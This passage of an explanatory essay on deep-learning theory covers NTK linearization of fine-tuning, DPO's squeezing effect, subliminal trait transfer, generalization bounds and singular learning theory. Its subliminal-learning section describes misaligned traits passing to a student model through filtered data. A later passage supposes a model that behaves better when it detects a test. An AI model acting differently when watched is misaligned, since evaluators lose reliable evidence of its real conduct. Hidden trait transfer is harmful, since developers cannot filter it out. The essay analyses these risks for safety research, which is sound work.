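The last assumption is odd, since a model that already solves the task has nothing left to learn. It also seems far from true of RoBERTa-base, the model they tested, which started near chance on most of the sentence-pair tasks. They tested the conclusion on 14 language tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label. The table compares fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent with kernel regression that uses the pretrained model's NTK. It gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over five random training sets.

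| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 | Kernel, 16 | Fine-tuning, 64 | Kernel, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Sentiment (MR) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Question type (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

By their criteria, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on 8. They chose the thresholds by hand, and some are lenient. For instance, the linear approximation passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

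Malladi and colleagues suspect that the failures come from bad prompts. The prompt for question types was little more than a colon, which hardly turns the task into the blank-filling the model was pretrained for. Prompts clearly matter, since leaving them out widened the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been about 3. But even when the kernel performs as well as fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may not have been linear. On news topics, the kernel did nearly as well as fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer, yet the fine-tuning runs did not show kernel behaviour, probably because the best learning rate was too large.

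These results cover one model, small datasets and, for Adam, only the early part of training. Later work does not show that the linear approximation holds for fine-tuning in general. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable from a pretrained start in networks that include transformer decoders, but again only if they are wide enough. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning is not always linear, and makes it so by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. Anyone using the approximation for a particular fine-tuning run should therefore measure how well it fits, or train in a way that enforces it.

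### Side effects of preference training

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, need much less linearity, because they approximate one training step at a time. Suppose a model takes a step on example $x_u$, and we want to know how its probabilities $\pi$ change on another example $x_o$. For a single output token,

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)=-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u)+O(\eta^2).$$

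Here $G$ is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training target, and $K$ is the NTK at the current weights. The factor $A$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. This formula holds for any sufficiently small step. To describe a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable. This assumption is weaker than assuming a constant kernel, and they checked it experimentally.

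They then fine-tuned language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred answers. Rephrased versions of an answer became more likely at first, because they are similar to it under the kernel, and then less likely as probability shifted to the exact answer. Scrambled answers became less likely from the start. The model also became steadily more likely to respond to one training question with the answer to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may explain some hallucinations.

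Ren and Sutherland's best-known result concerns *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. If DPO runs for too long, both answers often become less likely. The lost probability could go to the token that was already most likely. Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 80, 15, 4 and 1 percent, and we train against the last one. If the parameters are the tokens' scores, a gradient step of size 1 lowers the last score by 0.99 and raises the others by their own probabilities, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.04. The new probabilities are about 89, 8.7, 2.1 and 0.2 percent. The most likely token has become even more likely, and the two middle tokens have lost nearly half their probability, although training did not target them. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*.

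The example leaves out the half of DPO that pushes up the preferred answer's probability. If both answers were single tokens after the same prompt, the two pushes would cancel on every other token's score, and the preferred token would become more likely. Squeezing can therefore make the preferred answer less likely only when the pushes don't cancel, which may happen after two longer answers diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real models and leave a fuller analysis to later work.

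Their experiments support the main prediction. During eight passes of DPO, every answer they tracked lost probability, while the log-probability of the model's most probable tokens rose from −113 to −63. They also derived a remedy, which is to fine-tune on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO, so that DPO no longer lowers the probability of answers that are already very unlikely. This made the model slightly worse before DPO, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to those of the ordinary pipeline 69 percent of the time, and Claude 60 percent. A first-order formula deserves more trust when it suggests a seemingly counterproductive intervention that then works than when it only explains known results. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a different remedy, an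 optimizer that avoids sharply curved regions of the loss.

### A trait in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a more alarming side effect, *subliminal learning*. They told a language model, the *teacher*, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal more often. A developer who trains a new model on the filtered outputs of a misaligned teacher might pass on the misalignment in the same way.

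Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain subliminal learning. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough gradient step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs.

The first-order derivation is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and let $v=-\nabla\mathcal L_T(\theta_0)$ be the direction that lowers the teacher's training loss $\mathcal L_T$ fastest. The teacher takes a small step to $\theta_0+\epsilon v$. This changes its outputs on an input $x$ by about $\epsilon J(x)v$, where $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one step to reduce half the mean squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is

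$$\Delta\theta_S=\eta\,\epsilon\;\mathbb E_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,v,$$

and its inner product with the teacher's direction is

$$v\cdot\Delta\theta_S=\eta\,\epsilon\;\mathbb E_x\,\|J(x)v\|^2\;\ge\;0.$$

An average of squares cannot be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or, if the teacher's step left these outputs unchanged, does not move. Since $v$ points down the slope of $\mathcal L_T$, to first order the student's step cannot raise the teacher's loss.

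Suppose a model has two weights, a trait output equal to $\theta_1$ and an unrelated output equal to $\theta_1+2\theta_2$. The teacher raises the trait output by adding 0.1 to $\theta_1$, which also raises the unrelated output by 0.1. A student that trains only on the unrelated output matches it by adding 0.02 to $\theta_1$ and 0.04 to $\theta_2$, so its trait output rises by a fifth as much as the teacher's.

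A student with different starting weights has different gradients. If its unrelated output is $-\theta_1+2\theta_2$, correcting that output by the same amount subtracts 0.02 from $\theta_1$, which weakens the trait. Starting from the same weights guarantees the sign of the effect, but not its size.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The teacher and student have the same architecture and the same starting weights.
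- The teacher is one small gradient step away from that start.
- The student takes one small step of plain gradient descent.
- The student matches the teacher's full outputs.

The owl experiment satisfies only the first condition. The teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions. The student trains for many steps, usually with Adam, on sampled tokens. Sampling gives, on average, the same gradient as matching the teacher's full distribution, but filtering the samples changes that average.

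### Many steps on digits

Cloud and colleagues also studied a small classifier of handwritten digits, which is closer to the theorem's setting. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment to test whether the first-order explanation still holds over many training steps. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that stood for nothing. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of noise.

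After about 300 steps, the student classified an average of 55 percent of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent. The student's gradient pointed towards better digit classification on 78 percent of the steps. The alignment was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, or an angle of 89.6 degrees. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of the gradient at each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student still learned the spare outputs just as well. So in this network, a very small first-order effect adds up over many steps and accounts for nearly all of the transfer.

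The theorem doesn't guarantee this. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to a teacher that takes many steps. Part of the student's update keeps the favourable sign, but the guarantee no longer covers the whole update, because the weights drift and the teacher's steps on other examples interfere.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which also covers ordinary networks, found that transfer rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the shared start. It attributes the fall to the linear approximation failing.

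In a more restricted experiment, the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, while the student saw only digits and was trained to match only the teacher's digit outputs. Convolutional networks passed on practically none of the confusion. A fully connected network with four hidden neurons passed on about 41 percent of it, and wider ones passed on less. All the students started from their teacher's initial weights, so sharing those weights is clearly not enough for a noticeable effect.

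### Language models

The language-model results support the theorem most clearly on the importance of a shared start. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which would have no obvious explanation if the meaning of the numbers carried the trait. The theorem does not prove that transfer between different models must fail, but without a shared start there is no reason for the student's updates to favour the trait.

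*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains both the transfer and its failure across models by a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction to love an animal was found to act much like adding a fixed vector, called a *steering vector*, to those activations. Fine-tuning on the numbers teaches the student a similar vector, and undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait. Of 16 animals, those whose vectors could change the original model's preferences were generally the ones that transferred. Steering vectors from one model did not reliably help another predict its own number sequences, which fits the failure across models. This account also brings the prompted teacher closer to the case the theorem covers, since adding a fixed vector is like slightly changing an offset in the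 network.

The theorem is a poor guide to how strong the effect is after thousands of steps. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in any of three language models when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer did appear with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, but only with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, fitted the numbers about as well but did not transfer the trait, apparently because a few very large gradients overwhelmed the weak signal. They mention concurrent work that got transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning, but they could not reproduce it.

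Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trainable. More data could make it strong, and so could low-rank training or an explicit penalty on the weights, even though one might expect such restrictions to limit what the student picks up.

These results also suggest that the kernel regime is a bad model of the fine-tuning runs. Malladi and colleagues proved that if fine-tuning by plain gradient descent is in the kernel regime, LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel, so the two methods should have similar side effects. But subliminal learning differs sharply between them. The experiments don't contradict the theorem, because they used Adam and a rank of only 8.

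### Which tokens carry the trait

Other researchers have looked for the signal in the training text. Zur and colleagues proposed that some number tokens are *entangled* with animal tokens, so that making a number more likely also makes an animal more likely. Schrodi and colleagues then showed that transfer still occurs without the entangled tokens, and traced it to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would produce different next tokens. Excluding these positions from the loss removes most of the transfer, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token was under a biased prompt than under neutral ones. In sequences from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens accounted for 67 percent of the total difference on average.

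The entanglement idea may still be partly right. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), students matched the teacher's probabilities for every token except the one that expressed the trait, and acquired the trait anyway. The study attributes this to the geometry of the vectors that turn activations into token probabilities, and argues that steering vectors and entanglement are two descriptions of the same mechanism.

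The theorem allows the signal to be anywhere, so none of this conflicts with it. In the derivation, positions where the teacher's outputs differ from the student's contribute most to the step, so a few divergent tokens could supply most of it. But we cannot use the theorem to identify those tokens or to predict what else the student learns. In the two-weight example, the student's $\theta_2$ changed even though the teacher's had not. Something similar may happen in practice, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire a trait related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than they acquire the teacher's trait itself.

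The theorem and experiments together give developers good reason not to treat filtered data as safe when the teacher and student share a base model. They don't justify predicting that the student will inherit a particular trait, since that depends on the trait, the optimizer and how many weights are trainable. Choosing a teacher from a different base model would probably reduce the risk, but it wouldn't protect against traits that the text conveys through its meaning. Developers would still have to test the student for the teacher's trait and for related ones.

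## Bounds on how well networks generalize

Developers train and test a model on a finite number of examples, but they care about inputs that nobody has tried yet. A *generalization bound* is an upper limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Theorists used to derive most such bounds from *uniform convergence*, a condition on a whole class of networks, and for large networks the bounds were too loose to be useful. Some newer bounds are tight enough to be informative, though they usually apply to an altered version of the trained network.

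### Uniform convergence

Suppose someone chooses a network before looking at any data and then measures its error on $m$ random examples. The measured error is probably close to the true error. This reasoning fails for a trained network, because training picks parameters that do well on those particular examples. Uniform convergence avoids the problem by covering every network that training might pick. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of all these networks, with $\mathcal R$ and $\widehat{\mathcal R}$ again standing for the errors on new data and on the training set. A uniform convergence bound has the form

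$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|\mathcal R(h)-\widehat{\mathcal R}(h)\big|\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

In words, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible training sets, even the worst network in the class has a training error within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. If the class is finite, we can add up each network's chance of violating this, which gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

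For an image classifier with 1,649,402 32-bit parameters, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $\ln|\mathcal H|$ is about 36.6 million and $\varepsilon$ is about 19. The theorem therefore guarantees that the error on new images exceeds the training error by at most 1,900 percentage points. This bound is *vacuous* because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. Storing each parameter in a single bit would lower $\varepsilon$ only to 3.4. For the theorem to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, the network could have only about 45 parameters of 32 bits each.

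More refined bounds replace the number of networks with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. This doesn't help much. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) points out that the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, so the bound is vacuous unless there are at least as many examples as parameters. With a training set of 55,000 handwritten digits, a network with 72 neurons in its first layer already has too many parameters, because those neurons alone have 56,448 weights.

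### The same networks on random labels

Many theorists hoped to show that trained networks belong to a much simpler class than their parameter counts suggest. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea by giving every training image a random label and leaving the training settings unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100 percent training accuracy. It scored 9.8 percent on the test images, and guessing would score 10 percent. Trained on the true labels, the same network scored between 86 and 89 percent on the test images, depending on the settings.

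They repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand categories. A larger network learned 95.2 percent of the random labels and got 0.11 percent of the test images right. With dropout and weight decay, two standard precautions against memorization, the network still learned 91 percent of the random labels. Without any such precautions, a network trained on the true labels still classified 59.8 percent of the test images correctly.

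A network trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels has a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the optimizer and the number of examples is the same for true and random labels, so it must allow a gap of 90 points for both. This rules out explanations of generalization based on the VC dimension, on *Rademacher complexity* (how well a class of functions can fit random labels) or on *uniform stability* (how much one training example can affect the result in the worst case).

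The experiment did not rule out bounds that depend on the trained network itself. For example, a network that has memorized its labels might have larger weights than one that has found a pattern. But Zhang and colleagues also had some evidence against using the size of the weights to predict generalization. They fitted handwritten digits with a kernel method that picks the solution with the smallest weights. When they preprocessed the images, the size of the solution's weights rose from about 220 to 390, while its test error halved.

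### Bounds that grow as the error falls

Several groups nevertheless derived bounds from the weights of trained networks. These bounds typically depend on how strongly each layer can stretch its input and on how far the weights have moved from their random start, divided by $\sqrt m$. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested them on five-layer networks trained to classify handwritten digits. Training stopped once the network classified 99 percent of its training images correctly by a set margin.

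As the training set grew, the test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$. But the weights also moved further and the layers stretched their inputs more, so the bounds grew in proportion to $m^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error fell by 63 percent and the bounds became almost five times larger. The bounds therefore wrongly implied that more data hurts generalization. This is a more serious flaw than being too large, because a bound that is too large could still indicate what helps a network generalize. The problem was worst with very small training batches and less severe with larger ones.

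Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which every bound of the form above must fail, however cleverly someone derives it. Each input has a short signal part $x_1$ and a long noise part $x_2$. The signal is $2yu$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The noise has $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance $32/D$, and $D$ is much larger than $m$. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes a single gradient step, which gives the weights

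$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^m y^{(i)}x_2^{(i)}.$$

The classifier labels an input correctly when its score $y\,(w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2)$ is positive. The signal always contributes $4m\|u\|^2=4$ to this score. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because $w_2$ contains that example's own noise. On a new input, the noise is independent of $w_2$ and adds a random amount of typical size $32\sqrt{m/D}$, which is about 1 with $m=1{,}000$ examples and $D=1{,}000{,}000$ noise coordinates. Training examples score about 36 and new inputs score about 4, give or take 1, so the classifier mislabels only about one new input in 25,000.

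If we reverse the noise in every training example, replacing $x_2$ with $-x_2$, and keep the signals and labels, the noise contributes $-32$ instead of $+32$. The scores fall to about $-28$, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction $\delta$ of datasets, but these must be the same datasets for every classifier. Suppose $\delta$ is at most a quarter. Then the bound fails on at most a quarter of datasets, and at most another quarter have a reversal on which it fails. For at least half of all datasets, it must therefore hold on both the dataset and its reversal. The classifier trained on almost any of these has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversal, so $\varepsilon$ must be nearly 1. Shrinking the class of classifiers cannot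 help, because the argument uses only classifiers that training produces, and these all have a tiny test error.

A linear classifier after one step is not much like a trained neural network, so the researchers looked for the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, much like data that others had used to study adversarial examples. They trained the network to classify points by sphere. As the training set grew from about 4,000 points to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point, although the moved points were also a typical sample from the two spheres.

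Pictures of the decision boundary showed why. The boundary usually runs between the spheres near a random new point, but near a training point it bulges far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general are simple on a large scale, which lets them generalize, but have intricate boundaries near their training data, which makes uniform convergence fail. The two-sphere experiment supports this, but it used only one artificial dataset.

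Nagarajan and Kolter's influential paper won an award for outstanding new directions at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, although one of the NeurIPS reviewers did not think the title's claim was correct. The result is limited to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be above or below the true error. It also doesn't exclude bounds for training with explicit regularization, such as weight decay. According to an older theorem, a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that this is compatible with the new result, since uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain how one algorithm performs on one distribution.

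### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

*PAC-Bayes bounds* do not depend directly on the size of the class. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution $P$ over the parameters, called the *prior*. After training, one may choose any other distribution $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(Q)\,\|\,e(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{m-1}.$$

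Here $\hat e(Q)$ and $e(Q)$ are the average training error and average true error of networks drawn from $Q$. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from the prior $P$, in units of information, and $\mathrm{kl}$ is the same measure for two coins that land heads with probabilities $\hat e(Q)$ and $e(Q)$.

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then searched around each trained network for a broad cloud of parameter settings that still fitted the data well. A broad cloud takes little information to specify. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the KL term was 5,144, or about one bit for every 64 parameters. The right-hand side of the bound is then about 0.094. Combined with a training error of 2.8 percent, this limits the true error to 16.1 percent.

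Across six architectures, the bounds on the error rate ranged from 16.1 to 22.3 percent. For a network trained on random labels, the KL term was 201,131 and the bound was vacuous, as it should be. These bounds are an advance on uniform convergence, but they apply to a network that draws new weights at random from a distribution for every prediction. On test images, the randomized version of the 471,000-parameter network had an error of 3.4 percent, about twice that of the ordinary network.

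The bound may depend on randomizing the weights. In the linear example with reversed noise, deleting $w_2$ leaves a classifier with very few parameters and an excellent bound. But Nagarajan and Kolter proved that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier, and that PAC-Bayes bounds on the original are nearly vacuous too. They suggest that bounds on altered networks may succeed because the alterations suppress the memorized noise.

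Compression bounds are simpler and apply to networks with fixed weights. Give each network $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$ that roughly halves with every extra bit in its compressed description. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal R(h)\le\widehat{\mathcal R}(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of possible losses. For an error rate, $\Delta$ is 1. To guarantee a gap of 10 points from 50,000 examples, the whole network would have to fit into about 1,400 bits.

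Language models have far more data, but Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues still needed extreme compression in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) because they counted whole documents as independent examples. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in which a small number of adjustable values controlled the weights. The bound on this model's next-token error was 96.4 percent, barely better than guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its average loss on new documents was 10.53 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens. The ordinary model's loss was 4.35 bits, equivalent to about 20 tokens, but its bound was vacuous.

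The next bounds covered much better models. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents, which gave them up to 1.2 trillion data points. They no longer had to change how the models were trained, only to round the finished weights. However, they also bounded a different quantity. Their theorem keeps the text before each position in the dataset and limits the model's average loss on new next tokens drawn from whatever process generates text. It doesn't cover new preceding text, which is what a deployed model receives. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still meaningful because many continuations are usually possible, and they found that an approximation of it correlated very closely with the performance of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

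Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the same kind of bound by measuring how much the loss varies between tokens. For a model with $N$ parameters, $b$ bits per parameter, $D$ training tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, their bound on the loss is approximately

$$\widehat{\mathcal R}+\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\text{rounding loss},\qquad \mathcal C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln2.$$

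Here $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss. The paper's typical example has 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, so $\mathcal C$ is about 1/9. The bound adds about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits) to a training loss of about 2.

The term $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ is the penalty for mixing the model's predictions with uniform guesses, which keeps any single loss from being very large. The best share of uniform guesses is about $\mathcal C/(1+\mathcal C)$. So the theorem covers a model nobody would deploy, one with coarsely rounded weights that picks a completely random token about one time in ten.

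| Work | Model the bound covers | Quantity bounded | Bound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Digit classifiers with random weights | Error on new images | 16.1–22.3% | 50% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 trained in compressed form | Next-token error, new documents | 96.4% | 99.99% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-7B with 2-bit weights | Next-token error, same contexts | 47.5% | 99.99% |
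| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-70B with 2-bit weights | Next-token error, same contexts | 58.3% | 99.99% |
| Finzi and colleagues | Typical model, 3-bit weights, one tenth guessing | Loss, same contexts | About 3.8 nats | About 11 nats |

The larger LLaMA model fits the text better but has the worse bound, because its compressed file is so much bigger. Finzi and colleagues found that bounds improve with scale when the amount of data grows in step with the model, which is how developers generally train models. In their experiments on Pythia models, the variation in the loss and the rounding loss shrank with size, but the two largest terms did not. Their evidence that those terms would eventually shrink too is that the models' training curves suggest the information a model stores grows only as about the square root of its parameter count. They acknowledge that this does not explain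 why the curves have that shape.

Compression works better for small changes to a known model, because only the update has to be compressible if the pretrained model is fixed in advance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### The assumption of one distribution

A held-out test set gives a much tighter guarantee and requires no theory of neural networks. The developer fixes the network before opening the test set, so $\mathcal H$ has one member and $\ln|\mathcal H|$ is zero. With 10,000 test examples, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error, with 95 percent confidence. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) confirms that even the best bounds for neural networks are much weaker than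 test-set estimates. The bounds are therefore most useful for explaining generalization, and a test set is the better way to measure a model's error rate.

But test sets and bounds both rely on the *i.i.d. assumption* that the examples and all future inputs are independent draws from one distribution. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) makes this assumption about the examples on which a model grades other models' answers. The token-level bounds allow tokens to depend on each other, but new tokens must still come from the process that generated the old ones.

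This assumption is probably the most important one for safety, because it fails in the cases that worry people most. Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.1 percent of test inputs, and 2 percent of its inputs after release are of a kind the test distribution never produces. None of these theorems limits its behaviour on that 2 percent, so the overall rate could be as high as about 2.1 percent. More tests from the same distribution would not reduce this figure. People who want to misuse a model also search for unusual inputs.

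A model may detect differences between testing and deployment. If it behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a valid bound of 0.1 percent on misbehaviour in tests would be compatible with any rate of misbehaviour after release. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, which a larger test set can't supply.

Even when the i.i.d. assumption holds, rare failures add up. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without one serious failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a hundred million conversations, a failure rate near that limit would still mean about 30,000 serious failures.

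### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* measures how much of parameter space fits the data about equally well. In a neural network, many parameter settings compute the same function, so the loss around a minimum is often flat in some directions. The theory calls such models singular.

It describes Bayesian learning. After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner gives each parameter setting $w$ a weight proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $L_n$ is the average loss and $\varphi$ is the prior. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*. The *free energy* of a region $W$ is minus the logarithm of its total weight, and for large $n$ it is approximately

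$$F_n=-\ln\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw\;\approx\;nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $w^*$ is the best setting in the region. The number $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with $d$ parameters it is $d/2$, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes. At a singular minimum it can be much smaller, so it can replace the parameter count as a measure of complexity.

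The learning coefficient describes how fast the good region shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If the loss is $w^2$, it stays below $\epsilon$ for $|w|<\epsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. The exponents are the learning coefficients, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$. For $\epsilon=0.0001$, the intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2. The free energy depends on the same exponents, since

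$$\int e^{-nw^2}dw\approx1.77\,n^{-1/2},\qquad \int e^{-nw^4}dw\approx1.81\,n^{-1/4}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the flatter valley has about ten times the total weight of the other, although both contain a perfect solution.

A Bayesian learner can prefer a solution that fits slightly worse. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.001 lower than solution B's, but its learning coefficient is 5 higher. Solution B has the lower free energy as long as $0.001\,n<5\ln n$, which is true up to about 54,500 examples. Beyond that, A has the lower free energy. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference for simplicity *internal model selection*. The preference is similar to a compression bound, because a larger good region takes fewer bits to specify.

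### Measuring the learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate a local version around the trained parameters $w^*$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimator as

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[L_n(w)\big]-L_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where the average is over parameters drawn with probability proportional to

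$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to $w^*$. In practice, a program starts at the trained network, takes many small gradient steps with added noise, and records how far the loss rises on average. With $\gamma=0$, the average of $w^2$ is $1/(2n\beta)$ and the average of $w^4$ is $1/(4n\beta)$, so the formula gives the correct values for the two valleys, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$.

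Researchers can also check the method on larger models whose coefficients are known exactly. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), these include some mixture models and, since 2024, deep linear networks of any depth. Lau and colleagues, who introduced the estimator, found that it came close to the exact values for deep linear networks. However, the noisy steps are not guaranteed to explore the region properly, and this is hard to check when the exact value is unknown.

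The estimate also depends on the sampling settings. A high $n\beta$ reduces the bias but makes the sampler move too little, while a low one lets it move into a different valley. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 157 ± 57 for a small network, using settings that did not carry over well from another network. For a single inactive neuron, the estimate was negative. A volume exponent of this kind cannot be negative, so the method had clearly failed there. Agreement on deep linear networks is good evidence that the estimator can work, but it still needs to be checked each time it is used in a new setting.

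### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The most obvious objection is that developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a path from one starting point and may never reach the largest region, whereas the posterior weights a region by its volume, wherever it is. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves that a noisy form of gradient descent is pulled toward singular solutions, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near the most singular ones, though it acknowledges that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to prefer such solutions. The proof excludes non-analytic activations such as the ReLU.

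Others study the trained network as if it were the centre of a small Bayesian model, without assuming that training was Bayesian. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes this approach and lists experiments that support it. The approach seems reasonable for describing a trained network, but explaining why training found that network requires more.

A supporter of the theory, commenting on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, agreed that the theory does not explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalize. The supporter sees its contribution as showing that very large models need not generalize badly under Bayesian learning, which could have saved theorists years of confusion. The supporter also expects the posterior to predict a good deal about where training runs end up. Another commenter objected that the theory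 shows only that networks strongly favour some solutions, not that those solutions are the right ones.

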